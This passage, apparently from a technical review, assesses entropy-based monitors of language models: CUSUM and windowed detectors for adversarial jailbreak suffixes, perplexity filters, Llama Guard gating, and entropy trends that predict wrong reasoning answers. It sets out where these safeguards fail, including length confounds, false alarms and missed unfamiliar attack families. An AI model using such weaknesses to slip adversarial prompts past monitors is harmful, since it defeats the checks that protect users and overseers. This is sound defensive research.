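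At the 69 per cent layer, this fits the data well. The mean entropy of the first three tokens had an AUROC of 0.773 on Llama, 0.920 on Qwen and 0.819 on Gemma, compared with 0.838, 0.931 and 0.772 for the slope. The last three tokens were close to chance in all three models. The AUROCs of the slope and the first three tokens also rise and fall together across layers, with a correlation of 0.90 over all 24 combinations of model and layer. On Qwen, for example, the slope scored 0.583 at layer 5 and 0.942 at layer 30, and the first three tokens scored 0.523 and 0.928. The slope seems to add something on Llama, but it adds almost nothing on Qwen, and on Gemma the first three tokens do better alone.

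These models process text from left to right, so the first three entropies depend only on the first three tokens. One harmful request in JailbreakBench asks the model to outline a business model for a fake charity, but its first three words, "Outline a business", are harmless. An AUROC of 0.920 from so little text suggests that the collections use different stock openings. A slope could reflect that difference even if the model hasn't detected any harmful intent.

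Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found something similar in detectors trained on hidden states. They used many of the same collections of harmful prompts, and their detectors were more than 98 per cent accurate on the collections used in training. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate, usually above 95 per cent. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 20.6 per cent, because the detector still flagged most of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to 96.0 per cent.

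Wang and colleagues' results show that the phrasing in these collections is distinctive enough for a method to score well without detecting harm. The parallel is indirect because they didn't study entropy, but the same test would be easy to run on entropy trends.

### The control with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects

The hardest test replaced UltraChat and WildJailbreak with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. Mean monotonicity AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, and tau fell to 0.351, 0.417 and 0.320. All six are below chance, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones.

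Nikolenko and colleagues describe these harmless prompts as adversarially crafted to resemble harmful content in structure. They think the trend reflects a prompt's structure, not its meaning, so it can't distinguish two sets of prompts with the same structure. They call the result a diagnostic and not a failure, since most requests to a deployed assistant are routine. They add that the score only compares prompts with a chosen harmless set and doesn't detect malicious content itself.

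The first half of that reading seems right, since a signal that tracked harmful intent should have persisted after the change, but the description of the prompts is less convincing. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that developers can check whether a model refuses too much. The harmless counterpart to the fake charity request asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues say that some of the harmless requests are borderline, but they are short, ordinary instructions with no role-play or disguise.

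Overlap between the two sets also doesn't explain why the AUROCs were so low. If the prompts had become indistinguishable, the AUROC would be close to 0.5, and with 100 prompts in each class it would usually fall between 0.42 and 0.58. Monotonicity's AUROC against AdvBench was within that range on Llama and Qwen, but against StrongREJECT it was 0.090 on Llama and 0.123 on Qwen. Reversing the score would turn these into 0.910 and 0.877, so monotonicity still separated the sets very well, but in the wrong direction.

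WildJailbreak is also a problem for the structural reading. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), the benign prompts in WildJailbreak's evaluation set imitate jailbreaks but have no harmful intent. Nikolenko and colleagues don't specify which of WildJailbreak's benign prompts they used. If they used the ones from the evaluation set, their harmless class looked more like jailbreaks than their harmful class did. A signal that responded to adversarial structure should then have separated the two classes poorly, yet this was the easiest comparison.

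### Could prompt length explain the results?

Differences in prompt length would explain several of these patterns. Saglam and Kalogerias report that HarmBench requests average 18 tokens and never exceed 39, whereas the jailbreak-like benign prompts in WildJailbreak average 191. No HarmBench request would fill a 50-token sliding window, so the study's trends are weak evidence of how such a window would perform.

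The appendix's version of monotonicity is especially sensitive to length. The upward changes minus the downward changes must equal the overall change from the first entropy to the last, so

monotonicity = 1/2 + (H_last − H_first) / (2V)

where V is the sum of the absolute changes from token to token. V grows with every token, which pulls the score of a long prompt towards one half. Suppose that entropy falls by an average of 3 nats from start to end in every prompt, with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and that a typical step is 1.5 nats. The average score is then about 0.44 for 18 tokens and 0.49 for 190. Monotonicity would separate the short prompts from the long ones with an AUROC of about 0.91, even though entropy falls by the same amount in both.

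The slope also depends on prompt length. If the entropy of every prompt followed the invented curve used earlier for surprisal, 3 + 4/√t nats, the expected slope would be −0.124 nats per token over 18 tokens and −0.005 over 190. With independent noise on each token with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the slope would separate the two lengths with an AUROC of about 0.96. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from the study, but they show that a detector can score near-perfectly even if the model processes harmful text no differently from other text.

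Length could also explain the opposite direction in Gemma. If entropy at its layer 19 normally rises over the first few tokens, short prompts will have steep upward slopes where the other models have steep downward ones. Length could explain the control result too. The examples from JailbreakBench's harmless set that Nikolenko and colleagues print are only 8 to 11 words long. If StrongREJECT's requests are longer, the harmless prompts would get the more extreme scores, as they did. StrongREJECT was also the hardest harmful set to separate from UltraChat in all three models, which would be expected if its prompts were longer than those in AdvBench and HarmBench.

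Length can't fully explain the signal, because it doesn't affect the entropy of the first three tokens. Different openings and different lengths probably both contribute, and the published averages don't show how much of the signal would remain without them. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length, topic, wording and perplexity to future work, and describe their method as a way to study the signal rather than a finished detector.

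Even small differences in prompt length can matter. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that character count alone distinguishes harmful prompts, averaging 86 characters, from harmless ones, averaging 74, with an AUROC of 0.654. It compares prompts within groups of similar length, which would be a sensible minimum for studies of entropy trends too. A better test of jailbreak detection would use the same requests with and without jailbreak wrappers, add harmless requests in the same wrappers, and use models with refusal training. It should also include the machine-written suffixes that CUSUM methods look for, because those change a prompt's entropy partway through, at a point that doesn't depend on the opening words.

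## Does change-point detection work better than a fixed window?

When someone appends a machine-written suffix to a harmful request, the statistics of the prompt change at a particular token. Change-point detection looks for such changes. Its best-known method, CUSUM, adds up deviations from a baseline and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. In the main comparison on prompts, CUSUM did better than fixed windows on most of the six models, but its lead was often small, and differences in prompt length may explain part of it.

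### Filters for prompts, windows and single tokens

The earliest filters, from 2023, set one threshold on the perplexity of the whole prompt. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts with machine-written suffixes, and nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Because prompts with a suffix are always fairly long, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. This raised the F2 score from 87.2 per cent for the best single threshold to 94.2 per cent. F2 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught) and gives recall more weight. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-written attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks,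 because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tried a windowed filter. It splits the prompt into blocks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if the mean surprisal of any block is too high, so a long request cannot dilute a strange suffix. They set each filter's threshold at the highest value among harmful requests without such a suffix. On each of five models, at most 1 per cent of the attacks got past either filter. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9 per cent. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high to justify blocking flagged prompts outright, and suggest sending the prompts to other defences.

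In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) label each token as normal or adversarial instead of using a fixed window. They assume that normal tokens follow the language model's probabilities and that adversarial tokens are drawn uniformly from all printable tokens. With 50,000 printable tokens, a uniform draw has a surprisal of 10.8 nats, so tokens above that level fit the adversarial label better. A default setting lowers this threshold by 1 nat, to 9.8.

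Each change of label adds a penalty of 20 nats, so a single rare word is seldom labelled adversarial. A run that starts partway through the prompt and lasts to the end gets the adversarial label only if its total surprisal exceeds 9.8 nats per token by more than 20 nats overall. This is very close to a CUSUM calculation. The method perfectly separated 107 prompts with suffixes from 107 without them, but all the suffixes came from one algorithm.

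Later attacks used suffixes that read more like ordinary text, which made perplexity filters less reliable. False positives also remained a problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers filters for material such as retrieved emails, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity.

### How CUSUM finds a break

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues) applies CUSUM to a model's next-token entropy as it reads a prompt. The detector, CPD Online, needs no training or second model.

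The detector computes its baseline from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of each conversation. It takes the median entropy μ of the prompt's tokens, then the median distance of the entropies from μ. It multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to get a spread σ, which equals the standard deviation if the entropies follow a bell curve. A few extreme tokens barely affect μ or σ. For example, if a very short system prompt had entropies of 0.4, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.1 nats, μ would be 2.0, the median distance 1.0 and σ about 1.5.

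The detector then standardises the entropy of each token in the user's message and updates a running sum, which starts at zero:

Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k)

The slack k is a fixed amount subtracted at every token, and it is zero in the main experiments. An alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. The estimated start of the suffix is the token right after the one where W was last zero.

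The table works through eight invented entropies with the baseline above. The suffix starts at token 5 and the threshold is 3.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | Z | W with k = 0 | W with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
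| 8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

With no slack, the alarm goes off at token 8. W was last zero at token 4, so the estimated onset is token 5, which is correct. The highest single entropy is only 1.4 spreads above the median. With a slack of 0.5, W never reaches the threshold on the same tokens.

At any token, W equals the largest total of Z − k over all runs of tokens ending there, or zero if every total is negative. CUSUM therefore behaves like a window whose length adjusts at each token. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* uses the most recent reset as an onset estimate to decide how much of a model's reasoning to delete and regenerate, with an extra margin of 64 tokens.

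### The comparison with windows

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six open chat models, each on 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 harmless prompts. The adversarial prompts were harmful requests with suffixes from five families of attack. The harmless ones came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. For each model, they chose harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of the three most fluent attack families. Whole-prompt perplexity did poorly because of this matching, so the result doesn't show how well such a filter would work on everyday prompts.

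The windowed filters split each message into blocks of 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens and used the highest mean surprisal of any block. The table gives the best window for each model. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a detector that flagged every prompt here would get 0.67.

| Model | Perplexity AUROC | Best window F1 | CUSUM F1 | Best window AUROC | CUSUM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
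| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CUSUM was clearly better on the two Llama models. On Vicuna 7B, a one-token window, which scores a prompt by its most surprising token, had a higher AUROC than CUSUM and an F1 only 0.001 lower. On all four Vicuna and Qwen models, CUSUM's lead in F1 was smaller than the standard deviation of its F1 across the five test splits.

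On Llama 2 7B, 79.6 per cent of the prompts that set off CUSUM were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for the windows. The other 20.4 per cent of CUSUM's alarms were false alarms on harmless prompts, so these percentages mix accuracy with location. Counting only attack prompts, the share was 100 per cent for CUSUM and 76 per cent for the one-token window. Longer windows are also at a disadvantage because any block that straddles the start of the suffix counts as a miss. The test favours CUSUM because its sum takes time to grow and the suffix always comes last. The percentages also measure where the alarm went off, not how close the estimated onset was to the true one.

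The published figures for Llama 2 7B imply that CUSUM caught about 84 per cent of attacks and flagged about 22 per cent of harmless prompts. The best fixed window caught a similar share of attacks but flagged about 42 per cent of harmless prompts. CUSUM did better on this benchmark, but it would still raise far too many false alarms to be the only basis for blocking prompts.

### Does the gain come from adding up?

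Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran CUSUM and a one-token window each on both surprisal and entropy, using Llama 2 7B, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the signal.

| Method | Surprisal F1 | Surprisal AUROC | Entropy F1 | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| One-token window | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Switching from the fixed window to CUSUM raised F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. With CUSUM, F1 was 0.06 higher for surprisal than for entropy, so accumulation mattered more than the choice of signal. Surprisal's advantage makes sense because surprisal depends on the tokens in the suffix as well as the model's uncertainty before each one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still used entropy elsewhere because they could take its baseline from the system prompt.

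Accumulation also makes a detector sensitive to prompt length, and the benchmark doesn't match prompts on length. If harmless prompts had independent token entropies centred on the baseline, then with k = 0 the highest value of W would average about 4.5 over 20 tokens and about 17 over 200, because a random sum tends to reach higher values over more tokens. If harmless questions tend to be shorter than requests with suffixes, some of CUSUM's success could come from the difference in length.

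The results for other values of k fit this explanation. At k = −0.5, the sum gains half a unit per token even when entropy is at the baseline, and F1 was higher on all six models. At k = 0.5, F1 fell on every model and dropped below the best window on both Vicuna models (0.71 and 0.70, against 0.77 for the window). Yet the textbook choice for k is positive, at half the expected jump. A different explanation is that ordinary user text has lower entropy than the system prompt, so a negative k corrects a baseline that is too high. Comparing prompts of equal length would help show which explanation is right.

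CUSUM's advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of suffixes and tested on that family, CUSUM at k = 0 had an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for windows. These scores are low partly because each test had many more harmless prompts than attacks. The comparison slightly favours windows, because they picked the best window length for each test afterwards. Still, these results give little reason to expect CUSUM to beat windows on a new kind of suffix.

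Accumulating evidence across tokens helped less in a related problem. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tried to detect when a model starts to make unsupported claims, using 33 features of each token. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, a simple linear score took 30.8 tokens to react and the best detector took 11.5. A better score for individual tokens accounted for 12.9 tokens of the improvement and CUSUM for only 4.5. These delays exclude onsets that the detectors missed, and the best detector caught just 24 per cent of onsets. CUSUM's contribution was probably limited because the made-up passages were short, averaging about 11 tokens, and because some features already combined information from several tokens.

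### How would a slope compare?

Neither Alshaalan and Rodrigues nor the earlier studies of prompt filters tested a slope. The trend statistics at intermediate layers don't make up for this, because most of the harmful prompts used with them were plain requests without a suffix. But the statistics of a sudden jump give a fair idea of what to expect.

Suppose that entropy jumps by one standard deviation and stays there for a 20-token suffix, with independent noise. If the monitor knows the normal level, the total entropy over the suffix averages 4.5 standard errors above normal. A slope fitted to those 20 tokens and the 20 before them averages 2.7 standard errors above zero. To match the total, the slope would need about 2.7 times as many tokens on each side of the jump, and many requests are too short for that. With only 12 tokens before the suffix, a slope fitted to the whole prompt averages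 2.3 standard errors above zero.

CUSUM loses some of this advantage because it has to search for the starting point, so it needs a higher threshold than a single sum would. A sliding slope also tests many positions, so its threshold has to be raised similarly. W also keeps growing while entropy stays high, whereas the slope shrinks.

A slope ignores the average level, so it would do better than CUSUM on harmless prompts with unusual entropy throughout. If a question in a language the model knows poorly had an entropy one standard deviation above the system prompt's, CUSUM would add about 1 to its sum at every token and soon raise a false alarm. Taking CUSUM's baseline from the start of the user's message could give some of the same benefit, but the baseline would be very noisy for a short request.

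### Dependence and recalibration

CUSUM has strong theoretical guarantees when observations are independent and each step adds the log-likelihood ratio, the log of how much more probable the observation is after the change than before it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main results. With threshold h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps, so h = 5 guarantees an average of at least 148. For high thresholds, no other method with the same false-alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. If entropy followed a bell curve and its mean jumped by one standard deviation, each token after the jump would add 0.5 nats of evidence on average. With one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, the delay would be about 14 tokens (ln(1,000)/0.5).

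CPD Online's standardised entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio, and neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim no such guarantee. Positive correlation between tokens makes the sum noisier, as it does a slope, so false alarms would be more frequent. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM-type methods can still locate a change in the mean under fairly weak dependence, given enough data, but the proof doesn't provide a threshold for a short prompt. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it. This requires a model that is more realistic but harder to fit.

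Itkin's results show that theoretical predictions of detection delay can be far off. His scores had a correlation of 0.94 between consecutive tokens. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens and the standard correction for dependence predicted about 126, but the actual delay was 11.5.

In practice, the threshold and baseline have to be set using normal data. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM-style monitor on a small model's answers to school mathematics problems. The monitor scored each token from 0 to 1 for entropy spikes and repeated text. When they guessed a baseline of 0.15, the alarm went off in 93 to 95 per cent of answers. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in healthy answers. About 60 per cent of alarms then fell on failing answers, which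 made up 38 per cent of all answers. The false positive rate still exceeded the intended 5 per cent.

Ettifouri and colleagues included repetition because a confident loop produces no rise in entropy. Surprisal minus entropy doesn't reveal the loop either, since both are close to zero. CPD Online would also miss it because it counts only upward deviations, so falling entropy would leave W at zero.

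A change in ordinary traffic can also make the calibration inaccurate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the harmless prompts with ones chosen to have two or three times the attacks' perplexity. CUSUM's average AUROC across the six models rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.884, while the windows' average fell from 0.833 to 0.804. But they chose a new alarm threshold for each condition, so the experiment doesn't show that an old threshold would keep its false positive rate. They acknowledge that a large shift in harmless prompts could require recalibration. Changing the system prompt would also move the baseline. With k = 0, an error of 0.2 spreads in the median accumulates to 20 units over 100 tokens.

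### Using CUSUM to decide which prompts need a closer look

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used CUSUM to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. They tested this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2 per cent) had adversarial suffixes. In a smaller test, where the harmless prompts had similarly high perplexity, CUSUM caught 84 per cent of attacks and flagged 18 per cent of harmless prompts. At those rates, CUSUM alone would flag about 610 attacks and about 3,000 harmless prompts in the larger set.

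When used as a gate, change-point detection only has to pick out prompts that Llama Guard can safely skip. At the threshold with the best F1, it avoided 22 per cent of calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 17 per cent of calls to the second. A stricter gate avoided 42 and 34 per cent of calls with almost the same F1, while the best windows avoided 18 and 14 per cent. The first version took 0.55 seconds per prompt, so skipping 7,301 prompts would save a little over an hour of computing. Recall for the first version fell from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 20 more missed attacks.

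The gate can only reduce the number of attacks caught, because a prompt that skips Llama Guard counts as safe. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that plain harmful requests have entropies similar to those of the system prompt. Many would therefore skip the classifier, which might have recognised them easily. The test set contained only suffix attacks and harmless prompts, so the reported savings don't account for plain harmful requests missed this way.

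## Does the entropy trend in a reasoning trace predict a wrong answer?

Unlike a jailbreak suffix, which starts at a particular token, a reasoning error can develop gradually or be present from the first line. Several studies from 2026 report that entropy changes differently over the course of right and wrong answers. The differences are large enough to help choose among several attempts at a problem. They are weaker evidence for a trend, because the scores that seem to measure one also vary with answer length and the model's overall uncertainty.

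### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

Research on reasoning uses "entropy" for two quantities. Token entropy, the one used so far, is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Answer entropy measures how much the final answers would vary if the model continued many times from the same point. To estimate it, a researcher stops the reasoning after a step, has the model finish the solution several times, and counts how often each answer appears. If five continuations give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18, the answer entropy is 0.95 nats.

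Token entropy and answer entropy can move separately. If a model splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" but every continuation leads to 12, token entropy is high and answer entropy is zero. A model may also write a line of algebra with near certainty even though its continuations from there end in different answers. Computing answer entropy requires the model to generate extra text at every step, so a monitor that only reads probabilities during generation can't do it.

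### Does uncertainty about the answer keep falling?

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Xinghao Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step, the model finished the solution five times, and Zhao measured the entropy of the resulting answers. He called a solution monotone if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. The 221 monotone solutions were right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for the other 79. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had a rank correlation of −0.06 with correctness, which is compatible with no relationship.

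Zhao repeated the test on all of GSM8K, on 500 harder competition problems (MATH-500), and with a second model.

| Model and problems | Number of problems | Share of chains that were monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full GSM8K | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
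| Mistral 7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

In the first two rows, the same model solved 63 per cent of the GSM8K sample but about 90 per cent of the full set. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much by chance, so something else about the set-up probably changed. Three more runs of 300 problems with different random seeds also had higher accuracy than the first, and their accuracy gaps between monotone and other chains were 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, an average of 9.1. For this model on GSM8K, a gap of about 10 points is more believable than the original 22.

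Whether entropy falls at every step is a weak predictor of whether an individual answer is wrong. In the sample of 300, flagging every chain with a rise would identify 42 of the 111 wrong answers but also flag 37 of the 189 right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.591. The number of rises is a better predictor. On MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7 per cent with no rise, 43.4 per cent with one, 24.2 per cent with two and 9.7 per cent with three or more. The published counts imply an AUROC of about 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.65 on the full GSM8K.

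Chain length probably explains some of that, because a chain with more steps has more chances to show a rise, and harder problems tend to need more steps. In the sample of 300, 81 per cent of chains with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 65 per cent of those with six or more. Zhao found that monotonicity still predicted correctness in this sample after adjusting for the number of steps, but reports no such adjustment for the larger sets.

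### What monotonicity implies for a slope

A slope combines the direction of a change with its size. Zhao didn't test slope, but a similar measure, the total drop in entropy, didn't predict whether an answer was wrong. Two invented chains show how slope and monotonicity can give different results.

| Chain | Answer entropy after each step (nats) | Rises | Slope (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
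| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.61, 0.67, 1.33, 0.50, 0 | 1 | −0.34 |

Chain B changes its answer halfway through, yet its entropy falls more than twice as steeply. A monitor that treated falling entropy as healthy would rate B higher.

Zhao's explanation for why the size of the entropy drop doesn't predict correctness is that some wrong chains settle quickly on a wrong answer and so show a large drop. Another explanation is that the most confident chains start with no entropy to reduce. If all five continuations agree after the first step and keep agreeing, answer entropy is zero throughout. Zhao's definition counts that chain as monotone, but its total drop is zero even though the problem was probably easy. Right answers did have a slightly smaller average drop than wrong ones, 0.59 nats against 0.68.

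Monotonicity may measure the level of uncertainty more than its shape, because five answers give a very noisy estimate of entropy. Suppose the model would reach one answer 80 per cent of the time and a single rival the rest of the time, and this does not change between two steps. The estimated entropy would still rise from the first step to the second in about 33 per cent of cases. If the model would reach the leading answer 98 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise in 9 per cent of cases. An uncertain model therefore produces more rises even when its uncertainty is constant. Comparing monotonicity with the average answer entropy over the whole chain would test this, but Zhao compares it only with the total drop and the entropy after the last step.

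The same coarseness explains why, in one of the robustness checks, Zhao's result was identical for every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats. With five answers, entropy can take only seven values, and the smallest possible rise is just over 0.10 nats, so changing the tolerance within that range could hardly have changed the result.

Simpler signals came close to monotonicity or did slightly better. The average log-probability of the tokens in the first reasoning step requires no extra generation and had a rank correlation of 0.17 with correctness, compared with 0.20 for monotonicity. When Zhao had the model write three complete solutions to each problem and kept the 221 problems on which they agreed most, accuracy was 70.6 per cent, against 68.8 per cent for the 221 monotone chains. The three solutions took about 830 tokens per problem, while Zhao puts the monotonicity test at about 1,500.

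A warning during reasoning would be more useful than one after the answer is finished. Zhao used only the first two changes in answer entropy and found a gap of 16.7 points between chains with and without a rise, with about 60 per cent of the computation of the full test. This gap came from the same sample of 300 as the 22-point gap, so it may be just as inflated. Bulut instead tested token entropy and surprisal over the first 512 tokens, and found that they added little to what could be predicted from the question alone.

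### Bursts and rebounds in token entropy

The Entropy Dynamics Instability Score, or EDIS, is based on token entropy and needs only one pass through an answer. Zhu and colleagues designed it after noticing that entropy jumped around more in wrong solutions. It counts two events:

- a burst, where entropy is more than 1.36 nats higher than it was w tokens earlier;
- a rebound, where entropy is more than 1.33 nats above its lowest earlier value in the answer.

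If B is the number of bursts, R the number of rebounds, and Var(H) the variance of the token entropies, then

EDIS = ½ (B + R) × (1 + Var(H))

An answer with 40 bursts, 60 rebounds and a variance of 0.5 scores 75. Lower scores suggest a more reliable answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested EDIS on 26,356 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, to problems from four benchmarks. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the tenth of answers with the lowest EDIS, 91.1 per cent were right, against 61.0 per cent of the tenth with the lowest mean entropy.

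These results pool easy school problems with hard competition ones, so part of the AUROC could come from telling the benchmarks apart. Choosing among answers to the same problem avoids this. With the largest pool of candidates, a vote weighted by EDIS was right 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for a vote weighted by mean entropy and 46.2 per cent for a plain majority vote. The advantage over mean entropy was 18 points at a sampling temperature of 0.6 but only 2 points at 1. Keeping only the most stable sixteenth of the answers raised average accuracy from 29.9 to 54.5 per cent for the small mathematics model, but only from 58.8 to 62.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

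EDIS contains useful information about correctness, but that information may depend little on the order of the tokens. Confident tokens, with entropy near zero, are common in mathematical writing. After the first one, the lowest earlier entropy stays near zero, so every later token above about 1.33 nats counts as a rebound. Shuffling the rest of the answer would hardly change that count. Bursts depend more on order, but an isolated spike after a confident token can also count as a burst. Recomputing EDIS on shuffled answers would show how much the order matters, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test.

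Length is a bigger concern, because B and R are raw counts. If 5 per cent of tokens count as rebounds, an answer of 300 tokens has 15 and one of 600 tokens has 30, even if entropy behaves the same way in both. A simpler count of abrupt changes has the same problem. It averaged 82 in wrong answers and 49 in right ones for the small mathematics model, and 134 and 37 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the paper doesn't give these counts per token.

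Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results show how much length can matter. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on the MATH benchmark, average surprisal detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.413, which is worse than chance, while total surprisal reached 0.907. Total surprisal is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the whole improvement must come from length. EDIS might still beat mean entropy after a length adjustment like the one Singh and colleagues applied to their features, but we can't tell from the published comparison.

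### Entropy drops as a reward

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy drops are larger and more frequent in correct reasoning, which seems to contradict EDIS. It studied models that reason at length before answering. The evidence is a plot of smoothed entropy for 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, in which the curve for right answers falls more sharply than the curve for wrong ones. The paper gives no AUROC or other measure of how well the decline separates individual right answers from wrong ones.

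The plot also has weaknesses as evidence for a trend. It pools attempts at different problems, so the right answers probably come mostly from the easier ones. Jiang and colleagues also stretched or compressed every curve to 501 points, which hides how fast entropy changes per token. After resampling, a fall of 0.5 nats over 2,000 tokens looks the same as one over 10,000 tokens, though it is five times as steep.

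The team then used entropy drops as a reward in training. For a reasoning trace of T tokens, the reward is proportional to

Σ max(H_{t−1} − H_t − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1)

This sum ignores every rise, so it doesn't measure a net decline. An entropy series that falls steadily from 2 nats to zero over 100 tokens has at most 2 nats of drops. A series of the same length that alternates between 1 nat and zero has about 50 nats of drops and no trend. In any series, total drops minus total rises equals the first entropy minus the last, which is a few nats in practice. In one of the trained models, the drops added up to roughly 280 nats per trace, and the rises almost exactly matched them.

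The reward therefore favours entropy that moves up and down a lot, which EDIS treats as a sign of failure. Both findings can be true if the models differ, or if EDIS mainly reflects the length of wrong answers. Training can also change how entropy fluctuations relate to accuracy. After the first phase of training with the new reward, entropy drops of more than 0.5 nats rose from 6.5 to 12.8 per 100 tokens, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.6 to 88.1 per cent. With a spike threshold set on the original model, the more accurate trained model would probably have looked less reliable.

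Jiang and colleagues' other results are about how training affects accuracy. Their full method, which adds a second phase that rewards shorter answers, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 68.4 per cent across five benchmarks, compared with 64.2 per cent for standard reinforcement learning. The 68.4 per cent comes from the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1 per cent. The model received the entropy reward only when its answer was right, so these gains don't test whether a lack of entropy drops indicates a wrong answer.

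### Estimating accuracy without using order

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's monitor, Entropy Sentinel, estimates the overall accuracy of a group of answers without using the order of the entropy values in each answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses a summary of each answer's entropy to estimate the probability that the answer is right, and the monitor averages these probabilities across the group.

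The researchers tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. In one test, they trained the classifier on two benchmarks, one easy and one very hard, and used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The average error was 3 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, 15 for GPT-OSS 20B, and between 7 and 13 for the other models. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models.

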